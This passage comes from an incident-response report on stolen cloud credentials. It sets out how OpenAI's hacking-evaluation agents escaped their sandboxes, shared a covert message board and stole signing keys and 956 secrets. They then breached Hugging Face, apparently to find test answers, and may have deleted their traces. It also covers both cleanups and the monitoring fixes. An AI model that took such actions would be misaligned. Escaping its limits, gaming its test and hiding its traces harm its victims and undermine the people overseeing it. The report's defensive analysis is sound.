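| Temporary credentials last 1 hour | 8 h 15 min | $24,750 |
| 10-minute detection and 1-hour credentials | 2 h 25 min | $7,250 |

Slow revocation adds little to the bill in this example. The same is true of the Mexican case, where the thief spent an average of about $1,700 an hour, so another 23 minutes would have added roughly $660. The delay matters more when the key gives access to data. Leon warns that someone with a deleted Google key could use that time to copy files the key's owner had uploaded to Gemini.

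### Stopping the jobs as well as the key

The formula can greatly underestimate the cost of stolen computing power, because a job may need the key only when it starts. If the thief in the example began on Saturday at 01:00 and the jobs ran until someone stopped them on Monday at 09:00, the jobs would cost $168,000, even though the last temporary credential would have expired on Saturday evening.

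The lab should first block the affected account from starting anything new, or the thief can use temporary credentials to replace each job that staff stop. It can then save what investigators need and stop the running jobs. Cloud machines often receive their own credentials, so a job left running may give the thief another way to start more. A job on the lab's own cluster, a group of machines run as one system, may also be able to collect other programs' credentials, as an intruder did at Hugging Face in July 2026.

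Staff next have to find whatever else the intruder created. Datadog Security Labs describes an intrusion in which attackers tried to use one leaked Amazon key from five internet addresses within 150 minutes. They created new users and set up infrastructure to keep their access. The intruders at the European Commission also used a stolen key to create a second one. The search should cover every region where the provider operates, including those the lab never uses, where nobody is likely to notice an unfamiliar machine.

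The Mexican developers deleted their key and disabled Gemini for their account, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*. Disabling Gemini gave them a second way to block requests while the deletion took effect, although Aikido did not measure how quickly disabling a service stops requests.

A spending cap limits the loss before anyone notices the theft. Tom's Hardware distinguishes between quotas, which limit the number of requests, and budget alerts, which only tell the customer that spending has passed a certain amount. An alert sent on Saturday night doesn't limit the loss if nobody reads it until Monday. In the worked example, a limit of 100 processors would have reduced the bill from $57,750 to $5,775, even if the theft had been detected no sooner.

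Capping each key's usage is harder for AI labs than for small companies, because a researcher may have a good reason to start thousands of processors at once. A lab could give most keys a low limit and require a second person's approval for large jobs. This would delay some experiments, but probably by much less than a thief occupying the processors would.

### Short-lived, narrow and device-bound credentials

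Tenable's *Reducing the risk from misused AWS IAM user access keys* describes Amazon's access keys as "essentially permanent credentials". Microsoft told the court that it advises customers to use Entra logins instead of API keys for production systems. Keys are still the default for most Azure services, presumably because they are easy to set up.

Microsoft believes Storm-2139 collected keys from public sources. If so, short-lived credentials would have hurt the group's business, because most would have expired before anyone found them. But programs would have to renew them constantly. If 10,000 programs each need a new credential every 15 minutes, the issuer has to handle 40,000 requests an hour, compared with about 830 if credentials last 12 hours. Programs also begin to fail within 15 minutes if the issuer breaks down. Like Sigstore's ten-minute certificates, short-lived credentials mainly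 protect against the use of copies that have left the machine.

Narrow permissions limit what a thief can do with a key while it is valid. Google keys restricted to Maps would not have given access to Gemini when someone enabled it later. But a lab that replaces one broad key with 20 narrow ones has to record and rotate all 20, and programs will fail when someone leaves out a permission they need. Narrow permissions are still worth the extra work for any key that can start large jobs, because few programs need to do that.

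A device-bound credential works only together with a private key held on a particular machine, ideally in a chip that prevents the key from being copied. The machine signs a proof for each request, and the service checks it along with the credential. A reseller who copied the credential to a proxy could not produce the proof, so Storm-2139's method would have failed. But both the customer's software and the provider's service have to support this, and the credential is awkward for programs that move between machines. Staff also need a way to enrol replacement machines, which an intruder could abuse to enrol a machine the intruder controls.

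Like a hardware security module, device binding doesn't stop an intruder who controls the right machine from obtaining signatures. Defenders would have to isolate the machine and withdraw its enrolment, then cancel any credentials that work without proof from the device.

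## OpenAI's research network, June and July 2026: a rebuild that did not hold

Between 26 June and 19 July 2026, OpenAI's own AI models took administrator control of a server in the company's research network three times. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, and they attacked the network while trying to pass the tests, without direction from an outside attacker. OpenAI rebuilt the server after the first time, but two days later the models were using it to reach the internet again.

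OpenAI described the events in an August 2026 technical report that includes a table timed to the minute. The models also broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

### A server that the agents shared

In the test, called ExploitGym, a model has to find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran the models as many separate agents and gave each one a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Agents often need to install software, but the sandboxes had no direct internet connection, so OpenAI let them fetch it from its own package server, which ran a product called Artifactory. The server had internet access so that it could download the packages. Many sandboxes logged in to it with the same credential.

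Agents began writing files to the server in April. On 12 May one of them left a note asking other agents for a file it lacked, and within a day others were leaving notes too, although OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart.

An agent stops when its test run ends, so any single intruder would have left without being evicted. But the notes stayed on the server, and later agents could use the credentials and methods in them. OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on a later version of the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days.

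### The first cleanup

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June, 20:15 | Agents gain administrator access to the package server |
| 26 June, 20:28 and 20:37 | They create two administrator accounts |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports scanning inside the research network |
| 29 June, 04:55 | Agents first run commands through a plug-in they have installed |
| 4 July, late evening | The agents' traffic makes the server fail |
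| 5 July, 19:50 | Responders open a security incident |
| 6 July, 01:16 | A rebuilt server comes online |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking evaluations |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 8 July, 16:01 | Agents start a new message board |
| 13 July, 08:46 | Agents steal the server's token-signing key and forge an administrator token |

After the alert of 27 June, responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym. They saw that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop, and it ran for another week.

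While recovering the failed server on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised administrator account, altered settings, and plug-ins that could run commands. They took the server offline, kept its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. The replacement was running less than five and a half hours after they opened the incident. OpenAI also removed the shared credential from new sandboxes, blocked the route agents had used to become administrators, and limited the requests agents could send. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, notes that the rebuild wiped the message board as a side effect.

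Rebuilding the server was sensible. OpenAI's table lists two administrator accounts, but its description of what responders found mentions only one. An overlooked account should not have mattered on a rebuilt server, as long as OpenAI did not copy over the old list of users.

The repairs seemed to work at first. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July. But less than 47 hours after the new server started, the agents succeeded by using a different weakness.

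The agents took longer to gain administrator access. On 9 July the rebuilt server issued access tokens valid for a year to agents that had not logged in, but their later attempts to become administrators failed. On 13 July they exploited a previously unknown flaw in how the server processed packages and read its signing key. They could then forge administrator tokens, much as Storm-0558 had forged login tokens with Microsoft's key. The alert that led OpenAI to the forgery came six days later.

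From 9 July the agents also tampered with the server's cache, which holds copies of downloaded software. They stored their own software there under a trusted name, so a machine requesting the genuine version could have received and run theirs. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did so. A cleanup that removed every rogue account but kept the cache would have left the agents' software there.

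### 19 July: the signing key in the cache

In a separate evaluation run on 19 July, agents from another internal model found the stolen signing key in the package server's cache. Earlier agents had left it there with the material needed to decrypt it and code for forging tokens. Anyone who could reach the server could read that part of the cache without logging in. The later agents decrypted the key and made a new administrator token, which the server accepted.

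The server still trusted the key, so they did not need an implant, a hidden program that keeps an intruder's access open. OpenAI had to make the server stop trusting the key. Deleting it from the cache would not have been enough, because agents had also copied it to a site outside OpenAI's network.

The new model was related to Astra, which OpenAI was preparing to release, but had gone through different later-stage training. Its agents inherited administrator access through a key stolen in an earlier evaluation run, so stopping only that run would not have prevented the key's reuse.

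Agents stole the key a week after the first cleanup, so the dates don't support the claim in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) that the cleanup was to blame for leaving the key readable. OpenAI left the key in the cache because it hadn't noticed the theft. Horatau's criticism of the server's design is stronger, because the rebuilt server still let agents read what other agents had left. Without that access, the key would have been much harder to find.

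Events moved quickly that day:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool reports unusual activity by identities belonging to the package server |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen cloud credentials to read 956 secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents take full control of a machine that hosts the package server |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account on the package server |
| 17:11 | Someone deletes workloads and storage volumes that agents had created |
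| 17:34 | Agents solve one of the evaluation's challenges in the intended way |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the evaluation |
| 00:55 the next day | Responders delete the administrator account |

OpenAI does not say who made the deletions at 17:11. They came 26 minutes before the responders' first listed action, so the agents may have been removing their own traces.

### 956 secrets, including the monitoring tool's

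The secrets came from OpenAI's cloud secrets store. They included the package server's master and join keys, and sensor credentials for OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool. Agents had first taken tokens for the build pipeline from a compromised machine. OpenAI does not list what the other secrets gave access to.

It is also unclear how much the leftover signing key contributed. In its report, OpenAI describes two groups of agents at work on 19 July, one using the key and the other using a publicly known flaw in Linux. OpenAI then says that "this escalation" gave access to the wider cluster and to a token for the secrets store. Horatau takes "this escalation" to refer to the group with the key, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) attributes the wider access to the group that used the Linux flaw. If Axios is right, retiring the key on 13 July might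 not have protected the 956 secrets.

A sensor typically uses a monitoring credential to identify itself to the central monitoring service, so someone who has copied the credential may be able to send false reports in the sensor's name, depending on the service's other checks. OpenAI does not say what the stolen credentials allowed, and reports no sign that agents used them. The alert at 12:03 came before the theft, so the theft doesn't cast doubt on it. But after 14:43, a lack of further alerts was weaker evidence that the agents had stopped.

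Responders in this position need a second source of information, such as activity logs that the cloud provider keeps in an account the intruder has never entered. They should also replace the monitoring credentials before relying on the tool to confirm that the intruder has gone.

OpenAI does not say in its report whether it replaced the 956 secrets. It probably replaced at least some, since it describes rebuilding the systems around them. The master and join keys are an obvious risk, because a new package server that reused either would have started with a key the agents had already read.

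### The second cleanup

Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 on 19 July, five and a half hours after the alert. During the first hours of 20 July they:

- removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created;
- disabled 311 repositories on the package server that agents had used for messages;
- shut down six workloads that the models had started on the cluster;
- blocked the routes agents had used to run commands on the package server and to take control of the cluster.

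Agents had created 22 accounts, which shows how quickly access had multiplied. The table of events lists two created before the July rebuild and one created on 19 July. OpenAI doesn't say when agents created the others.

OpenAI reimaged the machines it knew the agents had compromised, but did not say how many there were. It also began fully rebuilding the compromised cluster, the cloud service that managed it, its database and its storage. Responders blocked ExploitGym from starting and at first denied every research sandbox outbound network access.

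Agents had also set up public entry points that may have exposed a small part of the research network to the internet. OpenAI introduced controls to stop anyone from creating more. Blocking outbound traffic alone would not have closed the entry points, because they let traffic in.

This time, instead of returning the package server to service for the sandboxes, OpenAI first blocked their access to it and later removed it from that environment. After that, an administrator token forged with the stolen key no longer gave access to anything there. OpenAI does not say whether any server elsewhere still trusted the key.

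The investigation also helped connect the two companies' incidents. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI. They warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials.

### Shutting down the models

The intruder was a model, so OpenAI could restart it after an eviction by running another evaluation with the same model. An ordinary intruder may also come back, but the victim does not normally restart it. OpenAI therefore had to control the model weights as part of the eviction, whether or not anyone had tried to steal them.

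By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down every workload that used the family of research models involved, and OpenAI had locked down the weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model that had done most of the hacking, and of other models derived from it. It moved the family's checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began rekeying the checkpoints. OpenAI (2026) wrote in a 28 July update to its first public notice that it had deactivated and encrypted the main research model and barred researchers from using it.

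On 29 July OpenAI found another checkpoint from the same family and shut that down too. OpenAI calls it "low-traffic", which may explain why staff had missed it. Cloudflare missed four credentials because it wrongly thought they were unused. A list that covers only busy models can leave a similar gap, since a rarely used checkpoint can run an agent as well as a popular one.

Rekeying presumably means changing the encryption keys that protect the checkpoints. Large files often have a data key that encrypts the contents and a second key that encrypts the data key. Replacing only the second key is fast because the contents don't have to be encrypted again. But an intruder who has already copied the data key could still decrypt the file unless the owner re-encrypted the contents with a new data key. OpenAI has not said whether it replaced only the second key or re-encrypted the contents. Neither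 would affect a readable copy that had already left the network.

OpenAI's report does not say whether the agents read or copied any model weights, or whether their access would have allowed it. It reports no effect on customer data or product operation, but gives no similar assurance about weights. The lockdown is not good evidence of a theft, because OpenAI had to stop people from running the models whether or not weights had been stolen. The compromised cluster supported the sandboxes and may not have stored any weights. But the agents read hundreds of secrets whose purpose is unknown, one of which could have given access to stored checkpoints.

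The outside review cannot settle this, because the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure was outside its scope, as were the company's investigation and repairs. METR's investigators had access to more than 1,000 records of agents' work, but their assigned period ended on 13 July, six days before agents read the secrets. OpenAI says that the security firm CrowdStrike helped to validate its key findings, but does not say whether those findings covered the weights.

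### Why the first cleanup failed

| | First cleanup, 5–6 July | Second cleanup, from 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| Package server | Rebuilt and returned to service | Removed from the sandboxes' environment |
| Access | Agents' credentials revoked, shared credential withdrawn from new sandboxes | 22 administrator accounts removed |
| Underlying systems | No replacement reported | Known compromised machines reimaged; rebuild of cluster, database and storage begun |
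| ExploitGym | Resumed within two days | Blocked |
| Models | Kept in use | Shut down, with weights locked away |

The first cleanup replaced a compromised server, and as far as OpenAI has disclosed, none of the old accounts or plug-ins returned. The cleanup failed because OpenAI assumed that closing the route the agents had used would contain them. The new server still stood between the sandboxes and the internet, and OpenAI resumed running agents whose task was to find flaws. Blocking one flaw gave little protection because the agents could find another within two days.

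The July repairs also changed neither the tasks nor the agents' persistence, so the agents had the same reason as before to look for a way to cheat. They tended to do so when they could not solve a task legitimately. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and some may be impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

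OpenAI had trained the main research model during the weeks when agents could use the earlier message board and reach the internet. Its later review found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using unapproved channels and for probing the systems around them. OpenAI thinks this probably made it more obvious to the model that the package server could be turned into a message board. If so, part of what helped the agents return was in the model's weights, and wiping the board and rebuilding the server could not remove it.

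The second cleanup covered much more, but its results are limited evidence of how good the rebuild was. OpenAI's report records no return by the agents, but OpenAI had switched off the models involved, so they could not have tested the new cluster. The response also depended on finding every machine and foothold in the parts that OpenAI did not rebuild, and the checkpoint of 29 July showed that OpenAI's first list of models was incomplete.

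### Whether earlier warnings should have been enough

OpenAI's two accounts dated 26 August differ slightly on the early signals. The technical report says some of them "could have triggered an earlier response", and the summary says they "should have". The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than either account, since an earlier response might not have prevented the breach.

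The warning on 27 June came within 28 hours of the agents' first administrator access, before they had run any commands through the plug-in. Stopping the evaluation then would have limited the first compromise but might not have prevented the second. On 5 July, OpenAI had stronger evidence and took the server offline, but it restarted its evaluations two days later without understanding what the agents had been doing. An earlier two-day pause could have ended the same way.

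The observations in late May are more damaging to OpenAI. An internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reach the internet without permission. Agents regained both abilities on 8 July. The leaders of the July response did not know about the board or understand its significance, even though on-call staff had identified it on 27 June. Neither finding reached the people who later decided what to rebuild.

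The on-call staff had some reason to let the run continue. They had correctly traced the scanning to a test of hacking ability, where scanning a network is normal. OpenAI has not published their actual reasons. But they had also seen agents using the package server to get into the network, which the sandboxes were supposed to prevent. That was a good reason to stop at least the affected runs until someone had checked the server for other changes.

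Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI did not know its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of the agents' escape and calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". It also cites the administrator access to OpenAI's own systems and OpenAI's admission that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

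According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Other labs' incidents may show that such behaviour is hard to prevent, but they do not explain why OpenAI continued after its own warnings. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that no court has ruled on the claims and the 80 cases were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

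### What OpenAI plans to change

OpenAI had begun some of these changes by the time it published its report, and was still developing others.

| Problem in June and July | Change |
|---|---|
| Agents reached the internet through a shared server | Supporting services isolated, restricted or replaced; high-risk sandboxes limited to a cached internet service when a task needs one |
| Agents moved from one machine to the wider cluster | Virtual-machine sandboxes, with separate network limits on the sandbox and on the cluster |
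| Agents created new routes into the network | Controls to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network limits |
| Agents found flaws unknown to OpenAI | Regular automated attacks on the network by OpenAI's own models |
| Warnings did not reach the leaders of the response | Set levels of severity that require escalation, and a list of teams to involve |
| On-call staff let the evaluation continue | Clear authority to pause runs, isolate systems and approve a restart |

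The separate network limits address the reasoning behind the first cleanup. In its new design, OpenAI assumes that agents will compromise some sandbox, service or machine, and that another barrier must then stop them. But two barriers are independent only if the same intruder cannot disable both. An agent with administrator control of the cluster might disable both the cluster's limits and the sandbox's, unless OpenAI manages them through separate accounts.

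OpenAI is also extending its automated monitoring of models' actions and of their chain of thought, the reasoning they write while working. The monitors did not cover the evaluations in July. OpenAI says its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. It made this estimate after learning what behaviour to look for, so the estimate is weaker evidence that the system would catch a kind of attack it has not seen.

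Staff now receive the most severe alerts at any hour, and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. If this rule had applied to the monitoring alert at 12:03 on 19 July, and someone had received that alert immediately, staff would have paused the runs by about 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the 956 secrets.

The same rule might also have changed the decision on 27 June, when on-call staff confirmed that the alert was real but judged that the run could continue. Under the new rule, staff must still pause a run after confirming that an alert is real. The rule would have helped only if OpenAI had classed network scanning by its own test agents as severe, and it is uncertain whether it would have done so. OpenAI is working on a system that stops evaluations automatically when nobody answers an alert, and on a tool that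 halts every run of a chosen test or type of agent at once.

In August, OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind was on hold, while some other research was slowly resuming. By October, according to SMARTmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely*, the company had paused training and evaluation in which its most capable models use tools, until stricter safeguards were ready.

The published plan is much less specific about credentials than about networks. OpenAI promises further controls on access to model weights and better monitoring of identities. It does not mention keeping signing keys in hardware security modules or limiting how many secrets one stolen credential can read. A hardware module could have prevented the 13 July theft from leaving a key for later agents to find. Narrower permissions in the secrets store would have left responders with fewer than 956 secrets to worry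 about. The monitoring tool's credentials could have been kept in a store that no research workload could open.

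## Hugging Face, July 2026: deciding what to rebuild

Hugging Face runs a website where people publish and download AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI's hacking evaluation broke into its internal systems, apparently to find the answers to their test. Hugging Face replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure. It relied on records and checks for the rest, so the cleanup depended on knowing where the agents had been.

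The agents got in by using a dataset to run their commands on the system that processes uploaded datasets. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents they were, and a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The company estimates that the agents spent two and a half days inside its infrastructure, according to a passage skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

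### 136 keys in one place

Hugging Face's clusters run on Kubernetes, software that decides which machine runs each program. Kubernetes stores credentials in objects called secrets, and anyone with permission to read a secret can read everything in it. One of Hugging Face's secrets held 136 production keys.

Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) gives the times of the main steps on 11 July:

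| Time (UTC) | Step |
|---|---|
| 17:33 | From outside, agents use temporary cloud credentials to list Hugging Face's networks and clusters |
| 19:53 | They begin taking full control of machines, 11 in all |
| 19:59 | They open an internal database with a long-lived credential |
| 20:23 | They read the secret that holds 136 keys |
| 21:23 | They use one of those keys to add a machine to the company's private network |
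| 22:43 | They reach a connector whose credential gives administrator rights on several clusters |

If each key had been in its own secret, readable only by the program that needed it, the agents would have had to take over more programs to collect them all. Splitting up the keys would not have stopped anyone with cluster administrator access, who can read every secret. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), a study of files the agents left behind, found that the agents listed every secret in the cluster.

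Another approach is to keep long-lived keys away from programs. Tailscale (2026), which makes Hugging Face's private network software, describes two ways to do this. A vault can hold the long-lived key and give programs only short-lived credentials, or a proxy can add the credential to each request so that the program never has it. Tailscale sells such a proxy and believes it would have prevented the agents from reading the 136 keys. That seems right, although an intruder who controls an authorised program can still use the proxy, as they could a hardware security module.

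The agents also found a token-signing key among the cluster's secrets and used it to make their own tokens, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. As in the Microsoft case, every service that trusted the key had to reject it to shut the agents out.

Replacing a key in the secrets store doesn't necessarily replace it in running programs. Before the attack, Hugging Face had described a system that automatically copies changed secrets into its clusters. Its engineers preferred to restart programs by hand because they wanted control over each change on a site that handles more than 10 million requests a minute at busy times. A program that reads its key only when it starts keeps using the old one until it is restarted. Meanwhile, an intruder who can still read the cluster's secrets could take the new key, as may have happened at Trivy. Hugging Face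 may have managed the 136 keys differently.

### One credential for several clusters

The connector that the agents reached at 22:43 used a single credential for several internal clusters. Because of a setup error, its account belonged to a Kubernetes group whose members have unrestricted rights. The newsletter tl;dr sec reports that the credential gave the agents administrator rights everywhere within one second.

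Two separate weaknesses combined here, excessive rights and sharing. Fixing either would have limited the damage, as this example with five clusters shows:

| | Read-only rights | Full rights |
|---|---|---|
| One credential for all five | The thief can look inside five clusters | The thief controls five clusters |
| A separate credential for each | The thief can look inside one cluster | The thief controls one cluster |

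Separate credentials also make recovery easier. A new shared credential has to go to all five clusters, and an intruder who remains in any one of them may be able to read it. Suppose each cluster has a 10% chance of still containing an intruder after staff have cleaned it, independently of the others. The chance that all five are clean is:

0.9^5 ≈ 59%

The new shared credential has a 41% chance of going to at least one cluster where an intruder can steal it. With separate credentials, the chance for each cluster is 10%, and a theft exposes only that cluster. Staff can also replace separate credentials one at a time as they finish cleaning each cluster. If someone later misuses one, staff know which cluster to examine first.

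This works only if each cluster stores its own credential and no others. If one connector holds all five, an intruder who takes it over still gets them all.

Kubernetes skips its normal permission checks for members of the unrestricted group, so deleting the permissions assigned to a member account has no effect. Staff have to remove the account from the group or make its credential stop working.

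### 181 devices on the private network

One of the 136 keys let a computer join Hugging Face's Tailscale network, which lets approved devices reach one another from anywhere. Hugging Face used the key to enrol machines that automatically test its software. The key was reusable and, according to Global Nerdy's *Would hardened Tailscale have changed the Hugging Face outcome* (2026), never expired. The blog's author works for a competitor of Tailscale.

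The agents copied the key to temporary computing environments outside Hugging Face and enrolled 181 devices. Tailscale gave each one the same access as a test machine.

A device needs an enrolment key only to join the network, and afterwards identifies itself with its own key. Replacing the enrolment key keeps new devices out but may not disconnect those already enrolled, so staff also have to delete the intruder's devices. They should revoke the enrolment key first, or the intruder can use it to add another device while staff delete the others.

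The agents gave their devices random names and used a new internet address each time, so searching for a known name or address would have missed most of them. It would be safer to delete every device with a test machine's access, then let the genuine ones rejoin with a new credential. This would interrupt testing, but staff would not have to tell the agents' devices from their own.

Hugging Face wrote in its 16 July disclosure that it had removed the attacker's foothold from the affected clusters, but it did not mention the enrolled devices. Tailscale doesn't explain how Hugging Face removed them either. According to noze, the security team cut off the agents' network access on 13 July, just before the agents' last recorded action.

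The 181 devices were probably not all connected at once. The agents worked in short-lived environments that started from scratch, so they would have had to enrol again in each new one. The attack ended just under 41 hours after the first enrolment, an average of one new device every 13 or 14 minutes. Most of the environments may have disappeared before the cleanup. But if an agent had saved a device's key elsewhere, it might have been able to reconnect as that device until staff deleted the device from the network.

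Global Nerdy reports that the agents could see 22 other devices on the network, including gateways to whole internal subnetworks and a connector to the company's source code. The agents reached the internal build systems and obtained GitHub tokens that, according to noze, let them change code. Deleting the enrolled devices would not have cancelled those tokens.

The agents turned off activity reporting on their own devices. Tailscale points out that the devices at the other end can still log each connection if the customer has turned that logging on. Investigators can use those logs to find which systems an enrolled device contacted, and so which other credentials it may have collected.

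Tailscale's preferred remedy is to stop using enrolment keys for cloud machines. Instead, a test machine gets a signed statement of its identity from its cloud provider, and Tailscale checks the statement before admitting the machine. If the customer sets this up carefully, a machine elsewhere can't obtain the statement.

*Hugging Face Breach*, by another competitor, NetFoundry, describes other protections that Tailscale already offers. A single-use key can enrol only one device, so a thief who finds it after use cannot use it again. Tailscale can also remove devices automatically once they go offline, which would clear those left by expired environments, and it can require a trusted machine to approve each new device. Tailscale recommends single-use keys too, and Avery Pennarun, who wrote Tailscale's account, accepts that the company should have made the safer options more obvious.

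### Reconstructing 17,613 actions

Hugging Face needed to know which credentials the agents had read and which machines they had entered. The agents had run their attack from an outside computer, and Hugging Face recovered some of their logs from it while stopping the intrusion. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it compared these logs with its own.

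In an animated replay of the attack, Hugging Face counts 17,613 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. The first were in OpenAI's systems and on the outside computer. Nearly 44% took place on 11 July. Most of the actions achieved nothing, but investigators still had to sort through them to find the ones that achieved something.

The agents had compressed and scrambled much of the data they sent out. According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only 25% of the secrets, and Hugging Face found the rest after working out how to decode the data. If the logs contained 100 stolen credentials, replacing only those found by the first search would have left 75 working, compared with the four that Cloudflare missed.

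Hugging Face protected itself against such gaps by replacing more credentials than it knew the agents had taken. It revoked and replaced the affected ones, then began a "broader precautionary rotation", as Cloudflare had done in 2023. It also advised users to replace their access tokens, although it had found no tampering with public models or datasets.

On 20 July, OpenAI warned Hugging Face about stolen credentials, which provided a small outside test of this work. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked the credentials, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

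The investigators used AI to read the logs. They first tried commercial models, which noze reports were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked requests containing the real attack commands that the analysis required. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of days.

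Because Hugging Face ran the model itself, it also didn't have to send stolen credentials to another company. But a victim that does this should use machines the intruder hasn't reached. Otherwise the intruder might read the investigators' findings, much as the intruder at Cloudflare could read tickets about the company's earlier cleanup.

Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test such a model before an incident. It adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. The advice seems sound even if providers create exceptions for investigators, because approval could take longer than a responder can wait.

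A model can also misread evidence, so investigators need to check its conclusions. Hugging Face could compare the agents' logs with its own platform records, which is a better check than asking a second model. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the company still had to correct its published account later, including the attack's duration, the description of the datasets and the statements about third parties. Nothing suggests that GLM-5.2 caused these errors.

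### Stolen credentials in public repositories

The agents stored some of what they stole in public repositories on Hugging Face's website. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, found two of these repositories. It catalogued 544 files and other objects and retrieved 510. Anyone who found the repositories could have done the same without logging in.

The files included access tokens, a temporary Amazon cloud credential that had more than three hours left when the agents posted it, and a database credential that would work until somebody replaced it. HiddenLayer reported everything to the affected party and does not describe any misuse by others.

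Hugging Face had to replace every credential in the repositories, including any the agents had never used. Even if it could have been certain that the agents were gone, someone else might have had the agents' copies, so stopping OpenAI's evaluation would not have made the credentials safe.

Deleting the repositories could not remove every copy either. Hugging Face sends uploaded files to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, where paying researchers can still download them. One file contained 55 sets of configuration data, some of which described how an internal system creates source code tokens and what those tokens allow. Hugging Face can change that system, but it can't take back what readers have already learned about it.

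HiddenLayer's files cover less than nine hours of an attack that lasted about 108 hours, and HiddenLayer could not decrypt many of them. Hugging Face can use HiddenLayer's catalogue to add credentials to its own list, but a credential's absence from the catalogue is no reason to keep it.

### Why Hugging Face rebuilt about a third

Hugging Face disclosed that it had rebuilt the compromised machines, but did not say how many there were. Rob T. Lee, writing for SANS, a security training organisation, put the figure at about a third of the company's infrastructure. Lee co-wrote the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026). The Alliance says he and his co-authors had a first-hand account from Hugging Face's response team.

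Lee does not say whether the third refers to machines, clusters or something else. That third was probably much more than the 11 machines in Intelliway's timeline. If those 11 were a third of the total, Hugging Face would have been running its whole service on 33 machines, which is hard to believe for a site that handles more than 10 million requests a minute. The agents had administrator rights on several clusters, so they could have altered machines that do not appear in the timeline.

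Lee explains that the company rebuilt so much because it could not tell scattered test code from real rootkits, malware designed to hide an intruder's presence. The agents were being tested on writing attacks on software, and they left material from the test on the machines they entered. A file that looked like malware might have been a test answer, a failed attack on Hugging Face or a working way back in.

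The agents' notes could also mislead investigators, because a model's notes may include steps that never happened. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends rebuilding from copies known to be clean rather than trying to reconstruct the agents' steps.

The amount of work involved also favours rebuilding. Suppose the agents could have reached 300 machines. Twenty contain a working implant, and another 180 contain only harmless test code that looks like one. Investigators who spend four hours on each suspicious machine need:

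200 × 4 = 800 hours

If they recognise 95% of the real implants, one of the 20 will remain. Rebuilding all 300 machines at half an hour each takes 150 hours, and nobody has to decide which files are dangerous. Rebuilding also removes any implants from the 100 machines that looked clean.

The comparison between rebuilding and inspecting machines depends on having automated rebuilds and clean copies ready. If rebuilding each machine took a day of manual work, inspection would look much better. Investigators also need to save copies of some machines first, since a rebuild destroys evidence of what the intruder did.

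A rebuilt machine can still be vulnerable to the same attack, as OpenAI's first cleanup showed. Hugging Face fixed the dataset-processing flaws that had let the agents in and tightened its rules on which programs its clusters would start. According to noze, it also blocked programs from reaching the cloud service that gives machines their credentials, which the agents had used to move further into the network.

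Hugging Face left about two-thirds of its infrastructure in place, which was riskier than Cloudflare's decision to reimage its entire global network after a much smaller intrusion. The agents' logs gave Hugging Face better evidence of where the agents had been than most victims have, but the 17,613 actions are only the ones it recovered. Any others could have taken place on machines it did not rebuild.

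A company that makes this choice needs a way to detect an intruder in whatever it doesn't rebuild. Hugging Face's monitoring produced warnings during the attack, but according to noze nobody connected them or raised their priority in time. The agents did most of their work over a weekend, and the company has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

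Lee also recommends planting fake credentials and systems, because agents have trouble telling them from real ones. A fake credential has no legitimate user, so any attempt to log in with it is a strong sign of an intruder. Planting a few in each cluster it did not rebuild would have given Hugging Face another way to test its belief that the agents had not been in those clusters.

### Checking code, packages and data

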